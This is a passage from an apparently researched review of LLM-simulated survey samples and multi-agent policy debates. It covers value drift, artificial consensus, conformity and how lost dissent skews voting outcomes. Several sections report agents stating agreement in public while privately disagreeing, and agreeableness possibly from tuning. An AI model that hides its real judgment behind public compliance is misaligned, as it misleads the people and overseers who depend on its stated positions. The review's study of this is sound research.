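Simulated samples have also had successes, the best known being the GPT-3 voters in *Out of One, Many*. *AI-generated survey data*, an online review of this research, reports a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 between their presidential votes and those of the real respondents across three elections. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas based on real survey respondents, and the personas' average feelings towards social and political groups resembled those in the original survey.

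The simulation by Morris and colleagues also came close on some questions, despite their sceptical conclusion. It was within 2.1 points of the real figures on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. A real poll of 1,000 people would have had errors nearly as large from chance alone. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic data with averages of real polls in 14 races. The typical error in the margin between the two parties was 6.4 points for the polls and 8.3 for the synthetic data, which is not a hopeless result for a method that interviews nobody about the race.

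In most of these cases, something in the persona closely predicts the answer. Morris and colleagues report that party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variation in presidential approval and congressional vote, and their profiles included all three. Pollsters have also published thousands of results on what Americans think of Trump, so a language model has had many chances to learn the pattern.

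Accuracy fell without these advantages. The same simulation missed by 12.8 points on how much people had heard about recent events in Venezuela and by 11.0 on a question about the federal budget. Morris and colleagues had earlier used a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, to simulate answers on whether to limit local zoning rules so that more homes could be built. The model put the wrong side in the lead, exaggerated support for both sides and produced almost no "don't know" answers. In another experiment, GPT-5.2 answered 52 questions on subjects including health care, education and technology, and its estimates were off by an average of 14.5 points per answer option.

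Training a model on survey data does not fully solve the problem of unfamiliar questions. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes a model that other researchers trained on the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. The model predicted missing answers to existing questions well but did less well on questions that had never been in the survey.

Most of the successes are also for whole populations, where errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In Morris and colleagues' study, the average error was 6.6 points for the whole public, but 10.4 for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. Li and colleagues argue that a simulation should meet a stricter standard, called structural consistency. Its proportions should be right for men and women, and also for every combination of traits, such as young men or rural men on low incomes. A simulation can be accurate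 at one level and wrong at the next, as in the earlier bypass example, where the simulated town's total was right but the results for both age groups were wrong.

A simulated sample may be good enough for a quick estimate of national opinion on a familiar partisan question, especially if the model estimates the percentages directly. *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that this worked markedly better than collecting single answers. Simulating a city council debate on a new zoning plan is harder. Nobody has polled residents on the plan, party affiliation may not predict much about who will object, and the personas have to speak as individuals. The council also needs to hear the objections of particular groups of residents, which an accurate citywide total would not supply.

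## How dissenting positions fade during simulated debates

Some dissenters are missing before a simulated debate begins because the personas do not hold the opinions of the people they represent. According to the third premise, the debate then makes the remaining dissenters abandon or soften their positions. Agents with different assigned values often end up agreeing, but the debate is only one possible reason.

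### Three routes to artificial consensus

*Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) describes artificial consensus as a failure in which agents settle on the same policy option regardless of the values they are supposed to apply. The agreement comes from the model, but an observer can easily mistake it for successful deliberation. Sela attributes artificial consensus to the bias that agents share when they run on the same model and to "debate capture", in which agents with minority values adopt the majority's position after hearing its arguments. The shared bias can act before or during the debate, so artificial consensus can arise in three ways.

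Suppose one of six agents is assigned the role of a shopkeeper who opposes closing a street to cars. The agent may welcome the closure from its first speech. It may oppose the closure at first but drift toward the model's default answer, whatever the other agents say. Or it may change its position because the other five agents favour the closure.

A simulated debate can end with six supporters because the dissenting persona, a shopkeeper, never held its assigned view, drifted from it while speaking, or yielded to the others. Asking the shopkeeper for its position privately before the debate reveals the first case. To distinguish drift from yielding, a researcher needs a second run in which the shopkeeper speaks equally often but cannot see what the others say. If it still changes sides, the others' arguments were not necessary for the change. This matters because hiding the agents' positions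 from one another could prevent yielding but not drift.

### Drift toward the model's own lean

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence of drift. The researchers had a language model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, including their positions on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A "default" agent was told only "You are an American", so its answers showed the model's own leaning. Each debate included one Republican, one Democrat and one default agent. Before the debate and after every round, the researchers privately asked each agent to rate the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10.

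The default agent's rating hardly changed, while the partisans moved toward it, mostly in the first round. On every topic except illegal immigration, the default agent leaned toward the Democratic view, and the Republican moved the most. Where the default agent had no clear lean, the two partisans moved toward the middle.

Two further tests make it less likely that the Republican agent yielded simply because it was outnumbered. When the researchers removed the default agent, the partisans still moved toward the model's leaning. When they paired Republicans with each other, again without a default agent, both became more moderate. People tend to do the opposite. In an English experiment that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite, Labour and Conservative supporters became more polarized after discussing government policy with their own side.

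The researchers then changed the model's political lean directly. They put 100 general political questions to a Republican agent, collected 20 answers to each, and trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on the 2,000 answers. The agents kept their original life stories, but in new debates on climate change and immigration all of them shifted toward the Republican view. Training on a Democrat's answers had the opposite effect. This is strong evidence that the model's lean influences the agents' final positions. But the models date from 2023, and the experiments do not show how much of the shift required a conversation, because no agent ever spoke alone.

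### Personas that do not express their assigned values

A persona can drift from its assigned values only if it holds them at the start. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested whether personas do, using about 1,200 based on real respondents to the World Values Survey. They placed each persona on two scales that political scientists use to compare cultures. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize tolerance and participation.

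The personas held about 4,000 conversations in pairs, on topics such as water limits for farmers, unions in retail and the retirement age. Each took part in about six conversations on average and kept a summary of earlier ones. Another language model then judged which values each persona had expressed. The strict standard required a persona to lean clearly toward its assigned values, while the lenient standard also accepted a balanced position.

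| | Expressed assigned values: strict | Expressed assigned values: lenient | Drifted later: strict | Drifted later: lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

By the strict standard, more than half of the personas failed from the start, and only 2% to 6% drifted later. Personas therefore seem far more likely to never hold their assigned values than to lose them.

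The measurements do not fully distinguish personas that changed during the discussions from those that failed from the start. Atif and colleagues judged a persona's starting values from its first two conversations, which averaged almost ten turns each. In the partisan debates of Taubenfeld and colleagues, most of the movement happened in the first round, so a persona that drifted or yielded that quickly would count here as having failed from the start. The drift measure compares the first two conversations with the whole history, which includes them, and this overlap makes later changes harder to detect. A persona might also hold values that never come up in a discussion of water limits. Atif and colleagues treat the percentages as approximate because judging values from dialogue is subjective.

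A simulation can exaggerate a minority value system as well as erase one, and the errors do not fit a simple account in which Western, liberal norms replace all others. The share of personas with both traditional and survival values grew from 10.3% to between 18% and 39%, depending on the model, while the share with balanced positions on both scales fell from 19.8% to between 7% and 13%. Several combinations that were rare among the real respondents, such as secular values with survival values, became more common. The topics may explain part of this, since a conversation about unemployment benefits gives any speaker reasons to talk about economic security.

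Demographic details seemed to keep personas from expressing their assigned values. In a smaller test, the researchers described 82 personas by their values alone. The share expressing those values by the strict standard rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only to 39% for Gemma. The comparison is imperfect because the smaller group had an even mix of value combinations and the full group did not. Still, the result is consistent with Wang, Shan and Ku's finding that models often answer from a demographic label even when they have better information about the person. Personas with a persuasive speaking style also had three to five times the odds of failing to express their values. Atif and colleagues suspect that a model told to persuade uses whatever arguments sound most effective instead of the persona's own.

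*Can AI agents make law?* (2026) had agents draft a constitution, with one agent, the "Hegemon", assigned to act as an adversary. The paper reports that in two of the six model families, the Hegemon agreed with the other agents from the start, before they had put any pressure on it.

### Debates compared with monologues

Jang and colleagues separated the three routes more clearly, using the Korean debates described earlier. When they surveyed the personas privately before the debates, the answers matched public opinion poorly. Across demographic groups, the share of GPT-6-sol personas that chose a given position differed from the share in national surveys by an average of 29 percentage points. Nearly all the personas preferred promoting flexible work for parents to raising the limit on parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of the public.

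The personas also misrepresented which groups disagree. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, the personas matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with 10 ties. All six models had similar problems, with average gaps of 23 to 31 points when calculated by question. Longer life stories did not help, as GPT-6-sol was 41 points from the public with no persona, 30 with four demographic facts, and 31 with a full profile.

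The main debates began with three agents on each side, which was possible for seven of the eight questions. Over three rounds, 35% to 50% of the agents changed sides, and a clear majority formed on six of the seven questions. The agents responded to one another's points and gave more reasons as the debate went on, so the transcripts looked like persuasion.

To test whether persuasion was responsible, Jang and colleagues ran the same agents in "sealed monologues", in which each agent spoke three times on the same question but saw only its own earlier speeches. The table shows the final share of GPT-6-sol agents that favoured the first of two policies. The share started at 50% in both the debates and the monologues.

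| Policy favoured | Public | All personas, before debate | After debates | After monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment over growth | 68% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Penalties over voluntary efforts | 54% | 43% | 42% | 33% |
| Climate adaptation over renewable energy | 70% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Renewable technology over recycling | 51% | 12% | 25% | 24% |
| Childcare support over curriculum reform | 58% | 79% | 93% | 97% |
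| Tax benefits over cash support | 56% | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Easier housing loans over reserved housing | 53% | 98% | 95% | 93% |

The agents' final positions were nearly the same in debates, where they could see what the others said, as in monologues, where they could not. In every row, they ended on the side that most personas had chosen before the debate. Across the six models, agents changed sides in 41% to 50% of the places in debates and 39% to 44% of those in monologues. In five of the models, the average difference between the final counts in debates and monologues was at most half an agent in a room of six.

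On six of the seven questions, groups ended with similar splits whether they began unanimously on one side, unanimously on the other, or evenly divided. For example, when six GPT-6-luna agents all started in favour of curriculum reform, all six ended in favour of childcare support. If the agents had simply followed the majority, they would have kept their original position.

Unstable answers cannot explain most of the movement. When the researchers repeated the survey without any discussion, 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers changed, but the changes went in both directions and the rooms stayed close to an even split. The rooms shifted only when the agents spoke, although the agents did not have to hear anyone else.

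These controls seriously weaken the claim that the majority argues the minority out of its position, because most of the changes in position that a reader would attribute to argument can occur without it. The results do not prove that agents ignored one another, since different causes can produce the same average. Comparing individual rooms, Jang and colleagues found that hearing the other agents changed the final count by about 0.3 agents more than rerunning a monologue did. Most of this effect came from the question about penalties, the only one on which the GPT-6-sol personas had been fairly evenly divided. Other agents may therefore have more influence when the model has no strong leaning of its own.

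The quality of a discussion is also a poor indicator of whether anyone changed sides. Two language models from other developers scored the debates for justification, respect and responsiveness, and debates in which nobody changed sides scored at least as high as those with many switches.

### Holding an agent to its position

A one-line reminder in the prompt can prevent most changes of side. When Jang and colleagues reminded each agent of its own survey answer before its first speech, the share that changed sides fell from 48% to 0% for GPT-6-sol and to 15% or less for the other five models. The reminder also reduced changes when the researchers assigned the sides, although up to 27% of agents still switched.

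The effect seems to depend on whether agents can see their own speeches. In a separate test, GPT-6-sol agents argued for an assigned side in an opening speech, and none of them switched sides. When the researchers hid an agent's own speeches from the transcript shown with the private survey, 47% chose the other side. Hiding an ally's speeches had no effect. Jang and colleagues could not tell whether the agents were staying consistent, persuading themselves, or treating the stated position as an instruction.

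Reminding a speaker of its dissenting position can therefore keep it from conceding, but this doesn't make the simulation realistic, because real participants sometimes change their minds for good reasons. If the prompt fixes every position, the final split is just the one the researcher entered at the start.

### A comparison with a real deliberative poll

In 2017, the South Korean government asked a panel of citizens to consider whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organizers surveyed the panel before it received information, after it had studied the arguments, and after a three-day meeting. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from answers to the first survey. They gave each agent a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion of the reactors. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of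 six.

The table gives the share in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After reading the arguments | After debate | After monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47% | 41% | 44% | 46% |
| GPT-6-luna | 70% | 63% | 45% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43% | 39% | 49% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 29% | 34% | 31% | 28% |
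| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51% | 35% | 37% | 46% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89% | 61% | 43% | 49% |

The real panel hardly changed its views during its meeting and ended in favour of resuming construction, while all six simulated panels ended with a majority against it. Starting closer to the public did not make the final figure more accurate, since Claude Haiku 5.5 had the most accurate starting figure and one of the least accurate final ones. The monologues again ended within 9 points of the debates. In three of the models, most agents at first favoured resuming construction, as most of the real panel did, but most opposed it by the end of the debate. A model's lean can therefore displace a majority view as well as a minority one.

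All six models could correctly name the real result when asked without a persona, so ignorance of it was not the problem. Changing the reactors' names did not bring any model's final figure more than 2 points closer to the panel's. The comparison is still unequal, because the real meeting included expert presentations, questions and moderators, while the agents had only short summaries and three rounds of speeches.

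The researchers also tested how much weight agents give to one another's arguments. They showed each agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label for the argument's source. GPT-6-sol agents switched sides 93% of the time when the argument was labeled as their own last speech, 74.5% with no label, 34% when it was labeled as an expert's, and 18% when it was labeled as another participant's. In every model, agents switched less often when the argument was attributed to another participant than when its source was unnamed. These results don't support the idea that agents are especially prone to agree with their peers, but the test used one argument from one participant, so it does not rule out that five opponents together would have more influence.

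### Conformity when there is a correct answer

Other 2026 studies found much stronger peer effects, mostly on questions with a correct answer. Agreement can be the right outcome on those questions, but Sela argues that a simulation of a policy question is supposed to reveal disagreement.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compares groups of agents with groups of people on a well-known logic puzzle, in which players choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao took 100 recorded group discussions and created one agent for each participant, with that person's initial answer as its starting belief. In groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the agent groups in ordinary chat mode and 96% when the model reasoned before answering.

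Hiding the other agents' messages cut full agreement in chat mode from 87% to 31%, so most of the agreement there depended on seeing those messages. In reasoning mode, full agreement fell only from 100% to 91%, because most agents solved the puzzle by themselves and abandoned the wrong answers Shao had given them. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with ordinary words like "maple" and "lantern", the reasoning agents still agreed 99% of the time, but 74% of the groups agreed on a wrong answer.

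The chat result differs from that of Jang and colleagues, whose debating agents also answered without reasoning first. The strength of the model's default may explain the difference. On most of the Korean policy questions, agents left alone moved to the same side. On the puzzle, chat agents left alone did not reliably reach the same answer, so their peers may have had more influence.

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, found that models can converge suddenly with little influence from their peers. Seven models from different companies judged whether code was correct. After the models saw one another's verdicts and reasons for one round, the share of unanimous decisions rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Asking the models to look again without seeing any other verdicts produced 80% of that rise. Showing them only the others' verdicts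 produced 91.5%, so the reasons added little.

It is also harder than it seems to show that debaters follow the majority. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that in groups of three that began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, the initial majority won 73% to 83% of the time. The majority would have won 67% of the time if each group had adopted the starting answer of one member chosen at random. The majority's advantage over random choice is therefore modest, and some of it may be because the majority was more often right.

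An agent that gives in may still retain the information behind its first answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni (2026) examined models' internal activity while they answered factual questions that required an intermediate step. Some agents that adopted a unanimous majority's answer still represented the intermediate fact that supported their original answer. The experiment also supports Jang and colleagues' finding about an agent's own words. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it could not.

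### Withheld dissent

Psychologists distinguish public compliance, in which people go along with a group without changing their minds, from private acceptance, in which they also change their minds. A summary of the speeches in a simulated debate would miss any dissent that an agent expressed only in private. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) uses its title phrase for public agreement that the agents' private judgments do not support.

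Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, worked out when a correct minority can survive this pressure. Their model has three main quantities. An agent that privately disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway with probability c. When it does so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. Agents that state their own view and see others dissent may reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this leads them to the correct answer. A small correct minority grows only if correction outweighs conversion to the majority:

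(1 − c)γ > ca, or equivalently c < γ / (γ + a).

If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the minority can win the group over only if agents withhold their dissent less than about 55% of the time.

In tests with nine language models, discussion helped less the further a team was above its threshold. Agents withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. Models that reason before answering withheld less but were more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately, which lowered their threshold. Encouraging dissent may not be enough for these models.

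Mansuri and colleagues designed the formula for questions with a correct answer, but it also suggests why minority values are more vulnerable. On a value question, reconsideration may not favour a well-founded minority. If agents that reconsider are equally likely to end up on either side, γ and the threshold are both zero. A small minority then shrinks whenever agents both withhold dissent and adopt the majority's view. If reconsideration instead leads agents toward the model's default, γ is negative for any minority that opposes the default, which makes that minority even more vulnerable. Drift and yielding would then reinforce each other. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) found that individual bias and conformity combined in this way to produce a biased group norm in simpler decision tasks.

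### Conformity on social norms

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) is the most relevant test of withheld dissent on value questions. The study placed 20 agents in discussions of 100 social norms and policies, such as a company's demand that staff return to the office. Sixteen agents privately opposed the policy and four supported it. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of the opponents made neutral or supportive statements in public.

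The prompts encouraged this result by describing the policy as widely accepted and telling the opponents that they wanted to fit in. When YS removed both, conformity fell but still ranged from 52% to 92%. These figures count neutral statements as conformity, so they combine agents that praised the policy with agents that avoided the conflict. They also come from a program that searched for words such as "concerns" and "reasonable". Its labels matched human judgments 82% of the time, and it tended to underestimate conformity.

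Most of the agents in each discussion were dissenters, but they behaved like a minority because the prompt, and then the conversation, gave them the impression that they were one. One open dissenter rarely changed this. After a new message announced serious concerns and asked whether anyone agreed, open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of the scenarios for seven of the eight models, and in 48% for GPT-4o. In human groups, learning that others privately share one's doubts can change behaviour quickly.

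Fear of isolation is the usual explanation for such silence among people. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents*, point out that this explanation does not directly apply to language models. The agents may instead be continuing a polite meeting the way such meetings usually go, or showing the agreeableness that alignment tuning rewards. None of the conformity experiments described here compared a tuned model with its base model, so they cannot show how much tuning contributes.

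Researchers measuring dissent need agents' public speeches as well as their private answers, because the private answers are not always more reliable. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), one participant kept repeating a false claim, and the other agents often adopted it privately but rarely endorsed it in public. Measures of similar wording cannot replace either source. Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, reports that two debaters' final statements had an average similarity of 0.88 out of a maximum of 1, but opposing statements about the same subject can also score highly.

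Agents that give up their positions sometimes choose an option other than the majority's. In an early version of Sela's system, small models read summaries of every other agent's criticisms and then reconsidered their choices. They tended to switch to whichever option nobody had criticized, often one that none of them had originally supported. Sela later reduced agreement by running the perspectives on different models.

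Agents can also change their opinions too little. In a small exploratory study, Shao used agents to replay a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, which had involved 20 participants in five groups. The question had no correct answer, and the agents held to their assigned opinions more firmly than the people had held to theirs. Five groups are too few to establish a general pattern, but the result is a reason not to assume that simulated debates always exaggerate agreement. The third premise holds for some models and designs. Where dissent does fade, the model's own lean is often enough to cause this without pressure from a majority.

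## What lost dissent does to the simulated policy outcome

The fourth premise is that losing minority values distorts the policy result. Whether it does depends on the rule that turns the participants' positions into a result. A small error in those positions can change the decision under one rule, even though a larger error would leave it unchanged under another.

### Majorities and supermajorities

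Suppose 60% of a town's residents support a new tram line and 40% oppose it, but a simulation of the town splits 95/5 in favor. The tram wins a majority vote in both cases, so a council that only wants to know which side is larger gets the right answer from the simulation.

The simulated margin is 90 points instead of 20. If large projects need a two-thirds majority, the real opponents can block the tram, but it passes easily in the simulation. The simulation also gives the wrong result for rules that depend on the size of the opposition. If the council has to hold a public hearing whenever at least 10% of residents object, it would wrongly conclude from the simulation that it can skip the hearing.

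To see how many decisions are at risk, suppose that the simulation exaggerates every majority in the same way. If p is the real support and s the simulated support, one simple rule is

s / (1 − s) = (p / (1 − p))^k.

Preference training would produce this pattern, with k = 1 + 1/β, if the starting model and the raters both split as the public does. The tram's real odds are 60/40, or 1.5, and its simulated odds are 95/5, or 19, so k is about 7.3 and β about 0.16. At that k, real support of only 52.4% becomes simulated support of two-thirds. Every proposal with real support between about 52% and 67% would therefore fail a two-thirds vote in the town but pass it in the simulation. A simple majority vote would have the same winner in both, because this exaggeration cannot move support across 50%.

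Real simulations also shift the centre of opinion, which can change which side wins. On three of the seven questions in Jang and colleagues' Korean debates, the GPT-6-sol agents ended on the side that most of the public had rejected. On two others, childcare support and easier housing loans, the majority was below two-thirds among the public but above 90% among the agents. The agents were evenly divided at the start of these debates, so the results were not forecasts of a referendum, but they show that simulations can both reverse the public's majority and exaggerate it.

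The South Korean reactor poll comes closest to direct evidence of a reversed policy result. The real panel backed resuming construction, but all six simulated panels ended against it. When Jang and colleagues told each agent how its real counterpart had first answered, five of the six simulated panels ended with a majority for resuming, mostly because the agents took the side they were given.

### Runoffs and second choices

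With three options, leaving out a small group can change the winner even if the simulation correctly identifies the leading option. Suppose a town has three plans for a disused factory site: offices (A), housing with a small park (B), and a large park (C). No plan has a majority, so the top two go to a runoff, and everyone whose first choice is C prefers B to A.

| | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
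| Real first choices | 40% | 35% | 25% | Runoff between A and B |
| Real runoff | 40% | 60% | – | B wins |
| Simulated first choices | 60% | 35% | 5% | A wins outright |

The simulation gets B's support exactly right. Its only error is to move 20 points of support from C to A, but it selects A, which 60% of residents would vote against in a direct contest with B.

A smaller error would also change the winner. If x points move from C to A, the runoff is 40 + x against 60 − x, and A wins once x is more than 10. The simulation can therefore get the winner wrong by moving fewer than half of C's supporters to A. The result also depends on where the lost supporters go. If the missing 20 points went to B, B would still win. If they were divided between A and B in proportion to their existing support, A would have 50.7% and win outright.

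Plan A wins in both the town and the simulation under a rule that picks the plan with the most first choices. A researcher who checked only that result would find no error.

Simulated second choices can also be wrong. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-6-sol personas the original Korean survey on housing policy, which had more than two options, and asked for a first and second choice. Of the personas, 98.8% put dedicated housing supply among their top two, compared with 33.7% of the real respondents. In a runoff, such uniform preferences could decide the winner even if the first choices were accurate.

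In a close contest, the choice of model may also matter more than the voters' profiles. *FlockVote* (2025), which simulated the American presidential election, found that most of the models it tested for Georgia favoured the Democrats by default. Small changes in wording shifted the results, and a change of position alone made "swing agents" switch their votes completely. The simulation came close to the real election result partly because its developers happened to choose a more neutral model.

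### Proportional rules

Simulation errors affect the outcome less under some voting rules than others. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, compared real votes with those of AI personas in three American presidential elections and in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents voted on how to spend part of the public budget. In the American elections, the personas' individual choices matched people's 84.5% of the time. In the actual Aarau vote, which had many projects and a more complicated ballot, they matched 5.7% of the time on average.

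The researchers then applied different counting rules to the Aarau votes. The "greedy" rule funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. The method of equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters, and a project wins if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Under equal shares and a similar proportional rule, the simulated result matched the real one 69.9% of the time on the researchers' measure, 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule. Equal shares tends to fund more projects, which makes matches more likely, but it still did 22.8% better when the number of winners was held equal.

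These results come from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. The personas also included information about each voter's project preferences, which is rarely available for a new policy. Removing it reduced the match by 18.1%, more than removing any other kind of information did.

A proportional rule cannot protect a minority that is missing from the simulation. Suppose a quarter of voters want a skate park costing 20,000 francs from a total budget of 100,000. Under equal shares, they control 25,000 francs and can pay for it themselves. If the simulation reduces them to 5% of voters, they control only 5,000 francs and the skate park is not funded. Random mistakes by individual personas may cancel out in the total, but the systematic loss of one group does not.

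### Objections, compromises and resistance

A simulated debate can produce the right winner and still fail at the tasks for which policymakers might want it most, such as collecting objections. If 12 people are drawn at random from the town with the tram proposal, the chance that none of them opposes it is about 0.2%. If the 12 are drawn from the 95/5 simulation, the majority still wins almost every time, but the chance that nobody on the panel can explain the objections to the tram rises to 54%.

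The value of an objection doesn't depend on how many people hold it. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a British case that involved no simulation. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice began a £3.7 billion reform that handed many probation cases to 21 private companies and paid them according to results. Probation staff objected, and a parliamentary committee warned in 2016 that the payment model could not work. Data on reoffending took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. The people who understood the problem were a tiny share of the public, so even an accurate opinion poll could have missed them. But the ministry went ahead despite their objections, so a simulation that included them might not have changed the decision.

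The objections that survive in a simulation may be the ones that officials could have predicted. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of public consultation on city planning, says that simulated audiences can suggest likely questions, such as those about cost and timeline, but that nobody has shown they reproduce the breadth of real preferences. A simulation might miss a shopkeeper's less obvious objection that a planned tram would block the only street wide enough for deliveries.

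A debate can produce many arguments even when the vote is lopsided. Jang and colleagues' agents nearly doubled their number of distinct reasons during the debates, and most gave reasons for both sides. The researchers therefore see more promise in using debates to find arguments than to predict opinion. But their surveys recorded people's opinions and not their reasons, so they could not test whether real opponents would give the same reasons as the agents.

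Missing or softened dissent also makes compromises look easier than they are. If the simulated shopkeepers drop their opposition in return for a promise to keep them informed, the council learns nothing about the compensation or change of route that real shopkeepers would demand. In the factory example, B is the compromise between offices and a large park. Once the simulation has lost most of the people who want the park, the council has little reason to consider B.

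*KITA AI* (Curto, 2026) presents a system in which agents debate a policy as different affected groups, without being forced to agree. If they fail to converge, the system reports that as a result, along with the reasons behind each position. This keeps the summary from hiding disagreement, but it cannot restore disagreement that the agents never had.

The last task is to show policymakers which groups will resist a policy. If most of the tram's opponents live or work along the route, the council needs to know that before construction begins. A simulation with 5% opposition would understate the problem. One that reversed the differences between groups, as some of the models Wang, Shan and Ku tested did, would lead the council to negotiate with the wrong people.

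### Agents that represent individuals

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiments on how agents' positions become a policy. The researchers, from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, studied "pluralistic agents", each of which interviews one person and then argues for that person's views in a group. The aim is to let people contribute to more discussions than they could attend, so the agents represent people rather than imitate them, as agents in most simulated debates do. Before recruiting people, however, the team tested the system on 368 simulated personas with demographic traits drawn to resemble the American population.

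In the first experiment, groups of five agents wrote rules for swarms of AI agents that work together. After each round, a separate model called the Policy Writer drafted a policy of three to ten rules. All 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed.

The personas were just as easy to please. They found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy in 90% of cases and in another group's policy in 69%. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well a policy represented their views, they gave their own group's policy an average of 4.65 and another group's 3.97.

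The personas scored their own groups' policies higher, which shows that representation had some effect. Their high scores for other groups' policies suggest that they wanted similar things, judged generously, or both. The rules were often similar. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 included human approval for some kinds of action, while only 35 protected an agent from punishment for reporting a problem. A policy can also satisfy many people if it contains a rule for each of them or a vaguely worded rule. The experiment had no human comparison group, so it does not show how much of this agreement was artificial.

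Anthis and colleagues responded by making the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for the others. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, minimal data collection, and personal ownership of data. The results varied more than before.

### Unequal influence over the budget

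The researchers used the budget task to test what gives an agent influence. They began 6,000 deliberations and dropped 53 because models refused to discuss biological research, which left 5,947. They randomly varied how long each agent's messages were, how cooperative and analytical the agent was, whether it stated its persona's preferences in numbers, when it spoke, and which of five models it ran on. They measured influence as 100 minus the total variation distance, in percentage points, between the budget the persona wanted and the one the group produced.

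Agents had more influence when they wrote more, cooperated less, spoke later or stated their preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than stating them accurately. Arguing more analytically made no significant difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least, with no significant differences among the other three models.

A parallel experiment with five of Google's Gemini models measured the size of these effects. The figures for length and cooperation apply the average effect per step to the whole range the researchers tested.

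| Difference between agents | Gain in similarity to the final budget |
|---|---|
| 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Least cooperative instead of most | 3.1 points |
| Preferences stated in numbers | 2.5 points |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 points |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | 1.3 points |

Each effect is small, but so is the benefit of having a representative. A persona's preferred budget was 75.0% similar to its own group's budget and 68.8% similar to other groups' budgets on the same topic, a difference of 6.2 points. The effect of writing long messages instead of very short ones was more than half as large as the effect of taking part.

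Anthis and colleagues did not test whether agents with minority views had less influence, so the consequences for minorities are inferred. Suppose one of five people wants to spend 70% of the privacy budget on data ownership and the other four want to spend 10% each. If the final budget is an equally weighted average of their preferences, data ownership gets 22%. That share falls to 16.7% if the dissenter's agent has half the weight of each of the others, and rises to 30% if it has double their weight.

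A minority is more exposed to the luck of the speaking order because it has fewer agents. In a group of five that speaks in random order, a lone dissenter has only a one-in-five chance of speaking last. If alignment tuning also makes an agent more conciliatory when it argues for an unpopular view, that agent could lose influence without abandoning its position. A private survey of the agents would then still record the dissent, even though it had less effect on the budget than its share of the group would suggest.

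A small, determined minority could also gain more than its share of influence by telling its agents to write at length and refuse to compromise. In the later study with human participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

### What 746 people thought of the process

For that study, Anthis and colleagues recruited Americans online, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each of the 746 people in the final sample tried three ways of dividing a budget, in random order and on randomly chosen topics. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. It used four mock interviews with personas to represent the other participants' views.

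Most people preferred taking part themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for representation by an agent and 6.1 for the single model. The paper reports that representation closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct discussion, but that figure comes from a separate questionnaire. On the 10-point scale, representation closed only a little over half of the gap. People rated direct discussion and representation about equally fair.

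Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately, but one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". Compared with the average participant, people with less cooperative agents viewed representation more favourably relative to speaking for themselves. Conservatives tended to be more satisfied with all three processes, which does not fit the idea that people will feel ignored when their views differ from a model's lean.

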